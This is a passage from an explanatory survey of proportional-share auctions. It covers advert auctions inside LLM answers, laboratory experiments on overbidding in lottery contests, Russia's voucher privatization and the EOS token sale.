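The ranking agrees with the theory, but the figure for the Kelly mechanism is too low for an equilibrium. The best possible welfare is at least 0.9, so equilibrium welfare is at least 0.675 under the 75% guarantee. If the strong bidder's value is 0.95 and the nine others' are 0.05, equilibrium welfare is 0.90. The bidders must therefore have spent much of the run away from the equilibrium. One likely reason is the coarse list of bids. In that example each weak bidder's equilibrium bid is about 0.0003, but the smallest positive bid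 on the list is 0.01. The average may also include early rounds, when Hedge still spreads its choices over the whole range. The experiment therefore suggests that a steeper rule gives higher welfare when bidders bid imprecisely, but it does not measure how much welfare is lost at equilibrium.

### An advert for every passage

Many chatbots use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program looks up documents related to the user's question and adds them to the model's instructions. In its original form the method picks a document at random, with a probability that reflects its relevance. Hajiaghayi and colleagues replaced the documents with adverts. They divide an answer into segments, such as sentences, and hold an auction for each one. Advertiser i bids b_i per click and has a relevance score q_i, and its advert wins with probability

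q_i b_i / (q_1 b_1 + ... + q_n b_n)

The language model then writes the segment around the winning advert. If all the bids are equal, each advert's chance of winning is its relevance score divided by the sum of all the relevance scores.

To draw the winner, the seller uses the random factors from the truthful lottery above, multiplying each score q_i b_i by e^ε, where ε comes from the Gumbel distribution. The highest noisy score wins, and the chances of winning are exactly proportional to q_i b_i. This is because 1 divided by the noisy score is a random waiting time that follows an exponential distribution with average 1/(q_i b_i). If each waiting time is the time until an alarm clock rings, the highest noisy score belongs to the clock that rings first. With exponential waiting times, each clock's chance of ringing first is proportional to its rate, which here is q_i b_i.

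The winner again pays the lowest bid that would still have won, but now pays it per click. Suppose BookHaven, a fictional bookshop, bids 3 with a relevance of 0.87 and draws a factor of 0.8, so its noisy score is 2.09. If the best rival's noisy score is 1.62, BookHaven would still have won with any bid above 2.33, so it pays 2.33 per click. Each draw of the noise amounts to a second-price auction, so honest bidding is best. This holds even if the relevance scores predict clicks poorly, because the bidder pays only when somebody clicks. Poor scores would still lower welfare by giving the space to the wrong adverts.

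The rule maximises what Hajiaghayi and colleagues call logarithmic social welfare. Its logarithm is Kelly's network objective with the weights v_i q_i, where v_i is the value of a click. Kelly's allocation is efficient because the weights are payments that users choose for themselves, whereas here each weight is an advertiser's whole value. An advertiser's value is also linear in its chance of winning, so maximising this objective spreads the chances out and does not maximise ordinary welfare.

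### Four advertisers and 500 runs

Hajiaghayi and colleagues tested the auction on one question, which asked for books similar to *To Kill a Mockingbird*. OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote three-sentence answers, with one auction per sentence. The four advertisers were invented companies.

| Advertiser | Bid | Relevance | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| BookHaven (books) | 3 | 0.87 | 0.54 |
| Velora (electronics) | 3 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
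| MassMart (bulk goods) | 2 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| EspressoEdge (coffee) | 2 | 0.26 | 0.11 |

The simulations ran each variant of the auction 500 times. Welfare and revenue in the next table are fractions of the highest possible value. The last column shows how similar each answer is to one without adverts, measured by turning both texts into vectors and calculating how closely these align, on a scale from 0 to 1.

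| Variant | Welfare | Revenue | Similarity to advert-free answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segment auction, repeats allowed | 0.660 | 0.371 | 0.700 |
| Segment auction, no repeats | 0.521 | 0.333 | 0.702 |
| Relevance ignored | 0.508 | 0.379 | 0.698 |
| Three adverts chosen at once | 0.524 | 0.238 | 0.715 |

The formula almost entirely explains the welfare figure for the basic auction. Dividing the sum of the four squared scores by the sum of the scores gives an expected value of 1.79, or 68% of BookHaven's 2.61. This is close to the worst case for any four honest bidders, which is 67%. In another scenario, with eleven advertisers, the formula and the simulation both gave 51%.

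The variant that ignores relevance has the highest revenue figure only because that figure adds up prices per click as if every advert were clicked. With payments weighted by relevance, which stands for the chance of a click, the segment auction earns 0.70 per sentence under the truthful payment formula, and the variant that ignores relevance earns 0.59. A plain second-price auction on the scores would always show BookHaven and earn 1.08.

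Choosing three adverts at once earns little because only one of the four advertisers loses, and each winner pays just enough to beat that loser. With eleven advertisers the gap nearly closed, at 0.453 against 0.482. The method also let the model decide where each advert fitted, and its answers stayed closest to the advert-free ones. The improvement from 0.700 to 0.715 is small but larger than the sampling error. Pasting the adverts at the end of the answer scored 0.671.

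### Leaving the advert out

The probabilities in the segment auction always add up to 1 across the advertisers, so each segment carries an advert even when none suits the question. Han and Dai (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Quality-Preserving LLM Advertising*, give the example of a question about what to visit in Hawaii, where the second sentence of a sample answer from the segment auction recommends a brand of skin cream.

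Their remedy is to give the advert-free content a value that depends on its relevance, and to admit an advert only if its bid times its relevance is at least that value. This works as a reserve price that is higher for less relevant adverts. In the Hawaii test, the advert-free text has a relevance of 0.80 and, by their chosen formula, a value of 1.67. An airline that bids 3 with a relevance of 0.62 scores 1.86 and can enter. The skin cream bids 2 with a relevance of 0.49 and scores 0.98, so it would have to bid 3.41 to enter.

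Han and Dai also drop the proportional rule. They choose among the adverts that pass and the advert-free text by maximising expected value minus a penalty for moving away from the odds that relevance alone would give. This makes each option's chance proportional to its relevance multiplied by an exponential function of its score. In the Hawaii test, relevance alone would give the airline 30%, a holiday-rental company 32% and the advert-free text 38% of the first sentence. Adding the bids changes this to 30%, 35% and 35%. A higher bid still raises an advertiser's chance, so there is a payment rule that makes truthful bidding optimal. But the odds now depend on the differences between scores, not their ratios as under the proportional rule. If every value doubled, proportional odds would stay the same but exponential odds would shift towards the highest score, so the seller has to retune the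 penalty whenever the general level of bids changes.

Over 100 trials, Han and Dai's single-advert auction earned 1.64 per advert, compared with 1.13 for the segment auction, and its answers were closer to the advert-free ones. But it showed only 2.15 adverts per answer instead of 3, so multiplying the averages gives revenue of about 3.5 per answer for their auction and 3.4 for the segment auction. In the version without repeats, their auction earned less in total, about 2.7 against 3.2. The evidence therefore supports better answers at roughly the same revenue, but not higher revenue. Their welfare comparison, 5.90 against 5.00, is even weaker evidence because it includes a value for advert-free sentences that Han and Dai chose themselves and that the segment auction can never collect.

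There is also disagreement about how to measure relevance. *LERA* (2026) uses an initial search to narrow down the adverts, then a language model to judge how relevant each remaining one is, on the grounds that standard retrieval scores may not match commercial aims.

### Choosing word by word

*Token-Level Advertising* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) runs the auction while a language model writes its answer, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the mechanism picks an advertiser at random and draws the next token from that advertiser's preferred version of the model. Each advertiser's chance of being picked starts out proportional to e^(V/β), where V is the advertiser's expected value from the answer, after a penalty for unnatural text, and β sets how strongly the mechanism protects the normal wording. After each token, the mechanism updates these chances, raising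 them for advertisers whose preferred wording made that token more likely. The final chances determine who gets the link.

The opening odds are those of a proportional lottery with e^(V/β) in place of the bid. If two advertisers had values of 10 and 5 regardless of the text, β = 5 would give odds of 73 to 27 and an average value of 8.66. With β = 1, the advertiser with the higher value would win 99.3% of the time. Liu and colleagues proved that the welfare loss with n advertisers is at most β ln n, which here is 3.47 for β = 5 and 0.69 for β = 1. They also proved that honest reporting is best at every step, even after an advertiser has seen the answer so far.

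Few advertisers could report a value for every possible next word, so the platform trains a model to do it for them. This weakens the guarantee in practice, because the theorem applies to advertisers that report their own values, and here the seller both estimates the values and uses them to set the price. The simulations used questions about workouts, holidays and cars, with three advertisers each. The winner's average value was 0.857 and its average payment was 0.831, so it kept about 3% of that value. The mechanism had the highest welfare and revenue of the methods tested, though the segment auction was not among them. The closest alternative, which generated a tailored answer for each advertiser and then ran a second-price auction, had a welfare of 0.508, compared with 0.521 for the mechanism.

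### Advertisers who never change their bids

*LLM-Auction* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba, tested the segment auction against its own design, which puts the bids into the language model's instructions and trains the model to write answers that get clicks on high bidders' adverts. A second language model simulated the users, asking 3,000 test questions and choosing which of 100 real adverts to click. The segment auction earned 82 per question, while the trained model earned 171 and showed fewer adverts.

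The simulator charged advertisers their own bid for each click under both designs. The segment auction's truthful payment is at most half of that for the same bids, so its real income would be 41 or less. The trained model does use own-bid payments, but a theorem by Zhao and colleagues shows that profit-seeking advertisers would then bid below their values. The test drew bids at random and did not let advertisers lower them, so the trained model's 171 is also an overestimate. Zhao and colleagues describe their simulator as a controlled sandbox, not a substitute for real users, although its clicks agreed with human judgements well above chance in a small check.

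They report that companies currently place adverts in fixed slots outside the AI-written answer, and that there are no public logs of answers with adverts built in. None of the designers above reports a live service that picks adverts by a proportional lottery.

Fixed bids also hide the problem of false names, which can be profitable under the truthful payment even if nobody splits a bid. Suppose BookHaven registered ten accounts, each with the same advert and a bid of 3, exactly what a click was worth. Its chance of winning a sentence would rise from 54% to 92%, and its average gain per sentence, weighted by relevance, would rise from 0.88 to 1.24 under the truthful payment formula. In all these advert simulations, each advertiser had one account and a bid set by the researchers.

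## Laboratory experiments on proportional auctions and lottery contests

Unlike software bidders, which follow a programmed method, people can be affected by confusion, excitement and pride. Since the late 1980s, economists have paid people to bid under the proportional rule in laboratory experiments. Most of these experiments are lottery contests for a prize of known value. Bae and Kagel's experiment is closer to a real sale because its bidders have private values and limited budgets. They describe it as the first laboratory test of the proportional auction.

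### Three bidders and two budgets

Bae and Kagel ran six sessions at Ohio State University in 2019 with 117 participants, most of them undergraduates. Three sessions used the proportional auction and three used the first-price auction. Participants bid in groups of three that changed every round. The computer drew each person's value for the whole good from the numbers 0 to 100, and a share of the good was worth the same fraction of that value. Everyone had a budget of 20 for the first ten auctions and 50 for the next ten.

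A tight budget reduces welfare much more in a first-price auction than in a proportional one. Suppose the values are 90, 60 and 30. With a budget of 20, all three bidders in a first-price auction bid 20, because anyone with a value above about 22 does best to bid the whole budget. The seller picks the winner at random, so welfare averages 60 out of a possible 90, and the seller earns 20. Under the proportional rule, if the bidders can foresee each other's bids, the first bids 20, the second bids 14.6 and the third stays out. Welfare is 77 and the seller earns 34.6. The proportional auction still gives larger shares to bidders with higher values, and it collects money from two of them. Liquid welfare, which caps each bidder's value at its budget, would favour the proportional auction even more, by 40 to 20.

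With a budget of 50, the first-price bids become 50, 40 and 20. The bidder who values the good most gets all of it, and the seller earns 50. The proportional auction hardly changes, with bids of 21.6 and 14.4 and welfare of 78. Bae and Kagel calculated that the ranking switches at a budget of about 30.

| Budget | Auction | Efficiency: predicted | Efficiency: observed | Revenue: predicted | Revenue: observed |
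|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Proportional | 87.4% | 87.7% | 30.4 | 29.7 |
| 20 | First-price | 81.1% | 81.2% | 19.9 | 19.8 |
| 50 | Proportional | 87.6% | 90.2% | 31.0 | 37.8 |
| 50 | First-price | 97.5% | 96.2% | 45.5 | 46.6 |

Efficiency here is the welfare achieved divided by the highest of the three values. (Bae and Kagel's own table gives 87.0% instead of 87.7% for the first row.) The ranking reversed on both measures, as predicted.

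Bae and Kagel report that all four differences between the formats are significant at the 5% level, treating each session as one observation. This overstates the evidence, because with three sessions per format, an exact two-sided rank test cannot give a p-value below 10%, even if every session of one format ranks above every session of the other. The closeness of the results to the predictions is better evidence, since three of the four revenue figures are within about 1 of the theoretical value.

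All participants had the tight budget first, so any effect of practice is mixed up with the effect of the looser budget, although Bae and Kagel saw little difference between early and late auctions.

In their online appendix, Bae and Kagel also simulated equilibrium bids for two to ten bidders. At a budget of 20, the proportional auction's lead over the first-price auction grows with the number of bidders, because more bidders in the first-price auction bid their entire budget but only one of them pays. At a budget of 50, the first-price auction is clearly ahead only with four or fewer bidders.

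### Never more than a quarter of the value

Under the proportional rule, a bidder with a linear valuation should never bid more than a quarter of what the whole good is worth to it. Let v be the bidder's value, b its bid and B the total of the rival bids. Its payoff is

v × b / (b + B) − b

so a little more money changes the payoff, per unit spent, by

v × B / (b + B)² − 1

Because (b + B)² equals 4bB + (b − B)², it is at least 4bB. The change is therefore at most v/(4b) − 1, which is negative whenever b is above v/4. So any bid above v/4 is dominated, meaning that the bidder would have gained by cutting it to v/4 whatever its rivals did.

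No lower limit would hold, because v/4 is the best reply when the rival bids add up to v/4. When the good is divided, the limit applies whatever the bidder's attitude to risk, because bidding v/4 gives a higher payoff than any higher bid for every possible B. In a lottery, this is true only of the average payoff, so the argument requires a risk-neutral bidder.

With values of at most 100, nobody in the experiment should have bid more than 25. The budget of 50 should therefore never have mattered in the proportional auction, and the budget of 20 could matter only to bidders with values above 80. This is why predicted revenue is almost the same under both budgets.

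People with high values often bid far too much when the budget allowed it. At a budget of 50, 53.1% of bidders with values above 40 bid more than a quarter of their value. Bidders with lower values did better, with 57.4% of their bids within 1 of the equilibrium. At the tighter budget, 55.9% of all bids were that close, and bids below the equilibrium were slightly more common than bids above it. The tighter budget may partly explain this accuracy, because it made dominated bids impossible for anyone with a value above 80.

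Overbidding cost the bidders little. Someone with a value of 80 who faces rival bids of 20 does best to bid 20, which earns 20. Bidding 30 instead earns 18, a difference worth ten cents. Bidders lost money in 13.3% of cases, compared with 9.9% if everyone had followed the theory, so they had few losses to learn from. They overbid even though they had an on-screen calculator.

Earlier work had tested private information in lottery contests. Brookins and Ryvkin (2013), in *An experimental study of bidding in contests of incomplete information*, gave contestants private costs, which affect bids in the same way as private values, and found partial agreement with theory for groups of two and four. Brookins, Matros and Tzachrista, in *Sequential Contests with Incomplete Information*, studied two-player contests where one person bids first and found that simple rules of thumb described behaviour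 better than the equilibrium did.

### Overbidding in lottery contests

Edward Millner and Michael Pratt ran the first laboratory lottery contest in 1989. Pairs of participants, reshuffled each round, bid for a prize of $8. In equilibrium each participant bids $2, but the average bid was significantly higher.

Nearly every later experiment also found overbidding. In *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments*, Sheremeta (2013) surveyed 30 studies in which all contestants valued the prize equally, and 28 of them found significant overbidding. The median overbidding rate was 72%, meaning bids were 1.72 times the equilibrium amount. At that rate, three or more contestants together spend more than the prize is worth.

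Two features of the design explain much of the variation between studies. Overbidding is greater when more people take part and, up to a point, when the experimenter gives them more money to bid with. The two studies without significant overbidding both capped bids well below the value of the prize. Chowdhury and Marini (2023) reanalysed the same studies and found that overbidding peaks when people have about 1.4 times the value of the prize to spend. They also found overbidding rates about 45 percentage points higher in experiments with a single round, which suggests that practice reduces overbidding.

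### A raffled prize and a shared one

Chowdhury, Sheremeta and Turocy (2014), in *Overbidding and overspreading in rent-seeking experiments*, tested whether people bid the same amount for a share of a prize as for an equivalent chance of winning all of it, as risk-neutral bidders would. At the University of East Anglia, participants competed in groups of four for 30 rounds, with new opponents and a prize of 80 "francs" each round. In some sessions they competed for the whole prize in a lottery, and in others they shared it in proportion to their bids.

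The experiment also varied the cost of bidding. A bid of e cost e with linear costs and e²/30 with convex costs, which is less than e for bids below 30 and more for bids above 30. With convex costs, a bid of 49 cost as much as the whole prize. The equilibrium bid is 15 in all four versions, because the bid times its marginal cost must equal 80 × 3/16 = 15. This condition is e = 15 with linear costs and e²/15 = 15 with convex costs, which also gives e = 15.

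| Version | Average bid | Median bid | Average cost | Equilibrium cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery, linear cost | 26.2 | 20.0 | 26.2 | 15 |
| Shared prize, linear cost | 23.0 | 17.5 | 23.0 | 15 |
| Lottery, convex cost | 29.0 | 26.0 | 39.4 | 7.5 |
| Shared prize, convex cost | 17.7 | 16.3 | 12.9 | 7.5 |

The treatment with a shared prize and linear costs is the Kelly mechanism with four identical bidders. It is arguably an earlier laboratory test of the proportional auction than Bae and Kagel's, though it had no budgets or private values. The average bid was 53% above the equilibrium and also above the limit of 20, a quarter of the prize.

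Each contestant received 20 on average, so people lost money on average in every version except the last. Sharing the prize cut the average bid by about 11 when costs were convex. With linear costs the reduction was smaller and not significant at the 5% level. Sharing also made bids vary less, both between people and from round to round.

Convex costs discouraged aggressive bids, as intended, but the average bid in the lottery still rose slightly. With linear costs, 8 of the 36 lottery participants mostly stayed out, typically bidding less than 1. Under convex costs, a bid of 10 costs only 3.33, and most participants bid between 20 and 30.

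Chowdhury and colleagues recommend combining a shared prize with convex costs because this produced bids closest to 15. But average spending was 72% above the equilibrium, compared with 53% for the shared prize with linear costs, because a few very high bids are extremely expensive when costs are convex. The median cost was only 17% above the equilibrium in both versions.

Other experiments give mixed results on whether sharing the prize reduces spending. Cason and colleagues also found lower effort with a shared prize. But *Overbidding in contests* (Sylwestrzak, 2025) reports an online experiment at the University of Warsaw in which 222 people competed in teams of three for a prize of 3,000 tokens. Teams spent slightly more when the prize was shared (1,466 tokens) than in a lottery (1,371), with most of the difference in the first five rounds. In equilibrium, a team would spend only 250,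 because its members would leave most of the spending to each other. Two single bidders competing for the same prize would spend 750 each, and the teams spent almost twice that.

Part of the disagreement may come from what participants see after each round. Sylwestrzak cites an experiment by Fallucchi, Renner and Sefton in which showing participants only their own results raised spending in the lottery and lowered it with a shared prize. A participant's own payoff shows fairly clearly whether a bid was too high when the prize is shared, but less clearly in a lottery, where an excessive bid often wins.

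### Why people overbid

The simplest explanation for why bids differ from the equilibrium is that people make mistakes. Economists usually model this with quantal response equilibrium, in which people choose better bids more often than worse ones but don't always choose the best. A completely confused person would bid at random between zero and their budget, so their average bid would be above the equilibrium if the budget is large and below it if the budget is small.

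Sheremeta tested this with four players and a prize of 120, for which the equilibrium bid is 22.5. People who could spend up to 60 bid 29.3 on average, and people who could spend up to 40 bid 21.0. Random bidding would give similar averages of 30 and 20, so people may have been bidding at random. However, a larger allowance may also make people feel richer and more willing to spend.

Mistakes also explain why overbidding increases with the number of contestants, since the equilibrium bid falls as contestants join while the range of possible mistakes stays the same. Sheremeta reports an experiment by Lim, Matros and Turocy in which the overbidding rate was 30% with two contestants, 61% with four and 230% with nine.

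Mistaken beliefs about rivals' bids cannot fully explain the overbidding. With four players and a prize of 80, the equilibrium bid is 15. A risk-neutral player should bid at most 20, whatever they expect rivals to bid, and should bid that much only if they expect rivals to bid 20 in total. The average bid in the lottery with linear costs was 26.2.

Another explanation is that people enjoy winning. Sheremeta asked participants at the end of an experiment to bid for a prize worth nothing, and more than 40% bid a positive amount. These participants had also tended to bid more for real prizes, though the correlation was modest, at 0.31. Some may have bid only because the experimenter asked them to, or because they were confused in both tasks.

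Nelson and Ryvkin (2024), in *Contests with sequential moves*, estimated the value of this enjoyment and tested whether it carried over to other contests. Groups of three Florida State University students competed for a prize of 240, and the average bid over 25 rounds was 84.9, compared with an equilibrium of 53.3. Bids in the last five rounds implied that winning was worth an extra 120, or half the prize. When people bid in turn and saw the earlier bids, the model with this bonus predicted total spending of 270 to 284, but actual totals were between 182 and 210. The last bidders spent about as much as predicted, while earlier bidders spent less, perhaps because they did not anticipate others' reactions. The test therefore does not rule out a joy of winning, but it does show that a fixed bonus is a poor way to forecast revenue in a new format.

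Misjudged probabilities are a weaker explanation for overbidding. In many experiments, people overrate small chances and underrate large ones. Standard estimates of this bias predict that two contestants will bid only about half the equilibrium amount and that 15 will bid slightly too much, but pairs also overbid. The bias also cannot explain why people overbid for a shared prize, where the bids alone determine the outcome. A joy of winning, at least in its simplest form, cannot explain this either, since a shared prize has no clear winner.

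Some people also seem to care about doing better than their rivals. In an experiment by Mago, Savikhin and Sheremeta, 67% of participants behaved as if they did. A higher bid shrinks everyone else's share, which a spiteful bidder counts as a benefit.

These explanations are hard to separate because most experiments test only one. Sheremeta's *Impulsive Behavior in Competition* tested them together in an eight-part experiment. All of the existing explanations had some support, but impulsivity was the most important factor. This fits the flat payoffs, which give bidders little reward for careful thought. For example, if three rivals each bid 15 for a prize of 80, raising one's own bid from 15 to 30 lowers the average gain from 5 to 2.

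How the experimenter describes the contest also matters. Kovenock, Song and Trevisan (2026), in *Identity-dependent externalities can mitigate overbidding in Tullock contests*, compared an ordinary three-player lottery with one in which losers' payoffs depend on who wins. They chose the payoffs so that both had the same equilibrium. Total bids exceeded the equilibrium in the ordinary lottery but did not differ significantly from it in the other. A theory of overbidding based only on the equilibrium cannot explain this difference.

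### Revenue and welfare

Overbidding can raise a seller's income well above the theoretical prediction. The four bidders in the linear lottery paid a total of 105 for a prize worth 80, compared with the predicted 60. Nelson and Ryvkin's three bidders paid a total of 255 for a prize worth 240, compared with the predicted 160. A seller could hardly count on the extra income in a real market, where people who keep losing money can leave.

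The effect on welfare depends on who overbids. If everyone overbids by the same proportion, shares and welfare do not change. For example, if the two bidders with values of 10 and 5 both bid 72% above equilibrium, their shares stay at two thirds and one third, while revenue rises from 3.33 to 5.73, more than the 5 that a second-price auction would earn. But the bidder with the lower value now pays 1.91 for a share worth 1.67, and would do better by not bidding.

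In Bae and Kagel's auctions with the looser budget, the overbidding came mostly from people with high values. It moved shares towards them, which explains why efficiency was 90.2% instead of the predicted 87.6%. Revenue was 22% above the prediction. The first-price auction still had higher efficiency and revenue. Overbidding mostly by people with low values would lower welfare. In the experiment by Kovenock and colleagues, the contestant with the least at stake overbid in both versions, while the other two did so only in the ordinary lottery.

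Most contest experiments cannot measure the effect on welfare at all, because everyone values the prize equally and any division of it is efficient.

In theory, early bidders should bid high to discourage later ones, and total spending should rise from 160 when everyone bids at once to 189 when they bid one at a time. In the sequential experiment, it instead fell from 255 to 206. Early bidders did not discourage later ones, who responded aggressively. Nelson and Ryvkin found no significant difference between neighbouring formats, but the downward trend was clear in the last five rounds. Sealed bids therefore look safer for a seller's revenue than bids published as they arrive, at least with three bidders.

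### Small stakes, students and few bidders

In Bae and Kagel's experiment, the whole good was worth at most $5 to a bidder, and participants had a minute to decide. A company spending its own millions would have more reason to work out that a bid was dominated. Laboratory money also comes from the experimenter, and Price and Sheremeta found that people bid less when they had earned the money beforehand. Laboratory budgets may therefore be a poor substitute for money that has other uses.

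The amount of overbidding also probably differs between groups of people. Price and Sheremeta found that women bid 25% more than men on average, but Nelson and Ryvkin found no systematic effect of gender. The 30 studies that Sheremeta surveyed took place in only five Western countries. Using students as participants may not be the main problem, since the participants in Sylwestrzak's experiment were 30 years old on average and still overbid heavily, though they too played for small sums.

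Three or four bidders are too few to test the 75% guarantee, whose worst case has one strong bidder and a crowd of weak ones. Random values from 0 to 100 rarely produce anything similar. People with high values in the laboratory also showed little of the restraint in bidding that causes the loss in theory. But weak bidders in a crowd might overbid even more, as the nine-player lottery suggests, and take a larger share of the good. An experiment with one strong bidder and a dozen weak ones could show which effect is larger.

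In these experiments, each participant's value was also proportional to the share they received, unlike the value of a good such as network capacity, whose first part is worth much more than the last. Participants also had the same budgets as their rivals.

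## Field evidence: vouchers, tokens, computing clusters and mining

The Russian government began holding proportional-share auctions in 1992, five years before Kelly proposed the rule for networks. Since then, a software company has used the rule to sell billions of dollars' worth of digital tokens, researchers have built a market in computer time with it, and Bitcoin miners have competed under it for new coins.

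Nobody can calculate welfare from the records of these cases, because they don't include the buyers' valuations. Suppose two buyers paid 2.22 and 1.11 and shared a good in proportion. If both had linear valuations and allowed for their own effect on the price, the whole good was worth 10 and 5 to them, and the sale achieved 83% of the best possible welfare. If both had curved valuations and took the price as given, the same payments could have produced an efficient split. Field evidence can still show whether people coped with the rule and how they tried to get round it.

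### Russia's voucher auctions

Between October 1992 and January 1993, 150 million Russians could collect a privatisation voucher from their local savings bank for 25 rubles, about five cents. They collected almost 97% of the vouchers. Each had a face value of 10,000 rubles, and its owner could sell it, put it into an investment fund or exchange it for shares in a state firm.

In Russia's voucher privatization, each firm held its own auction. Bidders submitted vouchers without naming a price, and the organisers divided the shares on offer equally among the vouchers. Boycko, Shleifer and Vishny, who advised the Russian government on the programme, describe this rule in *Voucher privatization* (1994). In their example, a firm offers 1,000 shares. Each voucher buys 25 shares if bidders tender 40 vouchers, but only a quarter of a share if they tender 4,000. Someone who tendered 10 of the 40 vouchers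 would get 250 shares, a quarter of the total, which is the proportional-share rule with vouchers as bids.

The advisers rejected the more usual design, in which each bidder names a number of shares and a maximum price, as too difficult for millions of people who knew nothing about auctions or the firms. Inflation had made book values useless, and a firm's true value could be anywhere from zero to 100 times its book value. Small investors who based their bids on book value might have ended up with no shares in good firms and all the shares in bad ones. Under the proportional rule, everyone who tendered a voucher for a firm got shares in it at the same price.

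Boycko and colleagues observed that the rule treats each investor as if they wanted to spend a fixed amount on a firm whatever its shares cost. Johari and Tsitsiklis later interpreted a Kelly bid in the same way. An expert who thinks a firm is overpriced can only tender fewer vouchers, so the price may be a poor guide to the firm's value.

The designers therefore let experts submit price limits alongside the simple bids. Suppose small investors bid 40 vouchers for 1,000 shares, and an expert offers to buy 500 shares at up to 0.1 vouchers each. The auction clears at 0.08 vouchers per share, and the small investors and the expert each get 500 shares. Without the expert, the price would have been 0.04. In practice, fewer than 2% of bidders set a price limit, and even large investors usually bid without one. The advisers concluded that these investors didn't know what the firms were worth either,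 and thought the shares were cheap enough to buy without a limit.

### How many firms, and at what price

Russia's voucher auctions began with 18 firms in December 1992 and continued into 1994. Boycko, Shleifer and Vishny (1993), in *Privatizing Russia*, count 2,418 firms by the end of June 1993 and 5,925 by October, with 6.35 million workers, about 32% of the industrial labour force. A complicated rule would probably have slowed the auctions, since local officials had to run every sale. Czechoslovakia sold its firms in one central process, adjusting prices over several rounds, but Russian managers were powerful enough to block any scheme that did not let them choose when to take part.

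The prices were very low. In the first seven months, bidders spent about 15 million vouchers, each worth less than $10, on roughly 3% of the equity of Russian industry. This implies a value of about $5 billion for all of the equity. Other calculations give up to $10 billion, about the value of one large American company. Russian manufacturers sold for about $100 per employee, a thousandth of the figure for American manufacturers.

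| Firm | Employees | Implied value | Value per employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZIL (lorries and limousines) | 103,000 | $15.9 million | $154 |
| Hotel Minsk, Moscow | 154 | $8.4 million | $54,600 |
| Moscow chocolate factory | 1,490 | $5.7 million | $3,840 |
| Uralmash (heavy machinery) | 34,041 | $3.9 million | $115 |

Bidders clearly distinguished between firms, and it was reasonable to bid more for a hotel in central Moscow than for an ageing machinery works. The hotel's managers had disguised its name in the hope of keeping the price down, presumably so that they could buy more shares themselves. Under the proportional rule, each voucher buys more shares when fewer rivals bid, so hiding the sale made sense, though it failed.

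The auction rule itself cannot be the main reason for the low prices, although in theory it can lower them, because a dominant bidder holds back and leaves the price far below what the good is worth to it. At ZIL, seven investors who appeared to have business ties bought 28 of the 30 percentage points of equity on offer. If they bid as one, with a linear valuation, the equilibrium price would be 1 − 28/30, or one fifteenth, of what the shares were worth to them. But ZIL sold for more per employee than the average firm.

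Boycko and colleagues also rule out outdated factories, which might account for a factor of ten but not a thousand, and a shortage of money, since Russians had moved perhaps $15 billion abroad in 1992 and foreigners were free to bid. They infer that buyers expected workers, managers and the government to take about 99% of the firms' value through wages, theft and taxes before outside shareholders received any of it. Voucher prices give this some support. They doubled shortly after President Yeltsin won a referendum in April 1993, and more than doubled again after he dissolved a hostile parliament that autumn.

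### Who ended up owning the firms

The average firm sold only 22% of its shares at auction, so the auctions affected ownership less than their fame suggests. Workers and managers had priority in buying the rest. In 78% of firms they chose an option that let them buy 51% of the shares at 1.7 times book value, which inflation had made a trivial price. Two small surveys, covering 55 firms in total, found that insiders held on average 70% and 61% of the shares, and outside investors 14% and 19%. The state still held most of the remainder.

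More than half of the outsiders' shares were in large blocks. Investors assembled these by buying vouchers from the public and tendering them in bulk, which the proportional rule allows. The advisers wanted large blocks because thousands of small shareholders would have had little reason to supervise a firm's managers. Tradable vouchers also let people who did not want shares get some money at once.

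Most citizens had a very small budget, so the conditions resembled those under which the proportional rule beat the first-price auction in Bae and Kagel's laboratory. In other respects the case is far from the theory, which assumes that bidders know their own valuations and that these differ. A share in ZIL was worth much the same to any small investor, and nobody knew how much. Efficiency also depended on what the new owners would do with the firms. Boycko and colleagues write that real changes had barely begun, so they judged the programme by their own estimate of whether firms would restructure. Because they had helped to design it, their claim that the auctions worked well deserves more caution than their account of the rule or their counts of firms.

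### The EOS token sale

The closest thing to a pure Kelly mechanism in a real market is probably the sale of EOS tokens by Block.one, a software company registered in the Cayman Islands. The sale ran from 26 June 2017 to 1 June 2018. Block.one offered 200 million tokens in the first five days and then 2 million in each of 350 periods of 23 hours. Buyers paid in ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain. Block.one's *EOS Token Purchase Agreement* (2017) gives the rule for each period:

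tokens received = ether sent × (tokens on offer / total ether sent by everyone)

There were no refunds. The US securities regulator, the SEC (2019), calls these "Dutch-style auctions", but they did not work like a Dutch auction, in which the price falls until somebody buys.

The SEC found that the 900 million tokens sold for an average of about $4.40 each, or just under $4 billion in total. Bloomberg puts the total at more than $4 billion and calls the sale the biggest digital token sale on record.

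Block.one's *Logically Consistent Principles for Token Distributions* (2017) argued that the rule makes it very expensive for one buyer to get most of the tokens. If everyone else sends $1 million, a buyer needs $1 million for half of the tokens, $3 million for three quarters and $99 million for 99%. The same arithmetic also makes a majority cheap in any period when other buyers send little. When the sale closed, 100 of about 330,690 wallets held around 75% of the tokens. This doesn't show how concentrated the buying was, because one wallet may belong to an exchange with many customers, one person may have many wallets, and buyers had been trading tokens since the first week. Splitting a purchase between accounts gains a buyer nothing when all buyers pay what they bid, but it hides who is buying.

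Buyers also had to commit their ether before they knew the price. The purchase agreement warns that other people could send a large amount later in the same period and "dramatically increase the price" for everyone. Waiting until the last moment was risky too, because the blockchain might not process the payment in time. *Interactive coin offerings* (2019) proves that no sale can avoid this problem while staying open to everyone. If one unit of currency always buys at least a fraction p of the tokens, the sale can never raise more than 1/p, so it eventually has to turn buyers away. The paper proposes letting each buyer set a maximum for the total raised and refunding the buyer if the sale reaches it. This is similar to the price limit that Russian bidders mostly ignored.

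In 2019 another company, LiquidApps, began a similar sale of its own tokens, with 444 cycles of 18 hours. According to its *DAPP Tokens Distribution*, LiquidApps divided each cycle's tokens equally between two groups of buyers who had registered in different ways, and applied the proportional rule within each group. The two groups could therefore pay different prices. If one group sent three times as much in total as the other, its members paid three times as much per token.

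### When the seller bids

A seller can bid in its own proportional sale without spending anything, because it pays itself. Suppose outside buyers send 8,000 ether for 2 million tokens, so they get 250 tokens per ether. If the seller secretly adds 2,000 ether of its own, the total rises to 10,000 and buyers get only 200 tokens per ether. The seller gets its 2,000 ether back and keeps 400,000 tokens. The buyers pay a price 25% higher, just as if the seller had offered only 1.6 million tokens.

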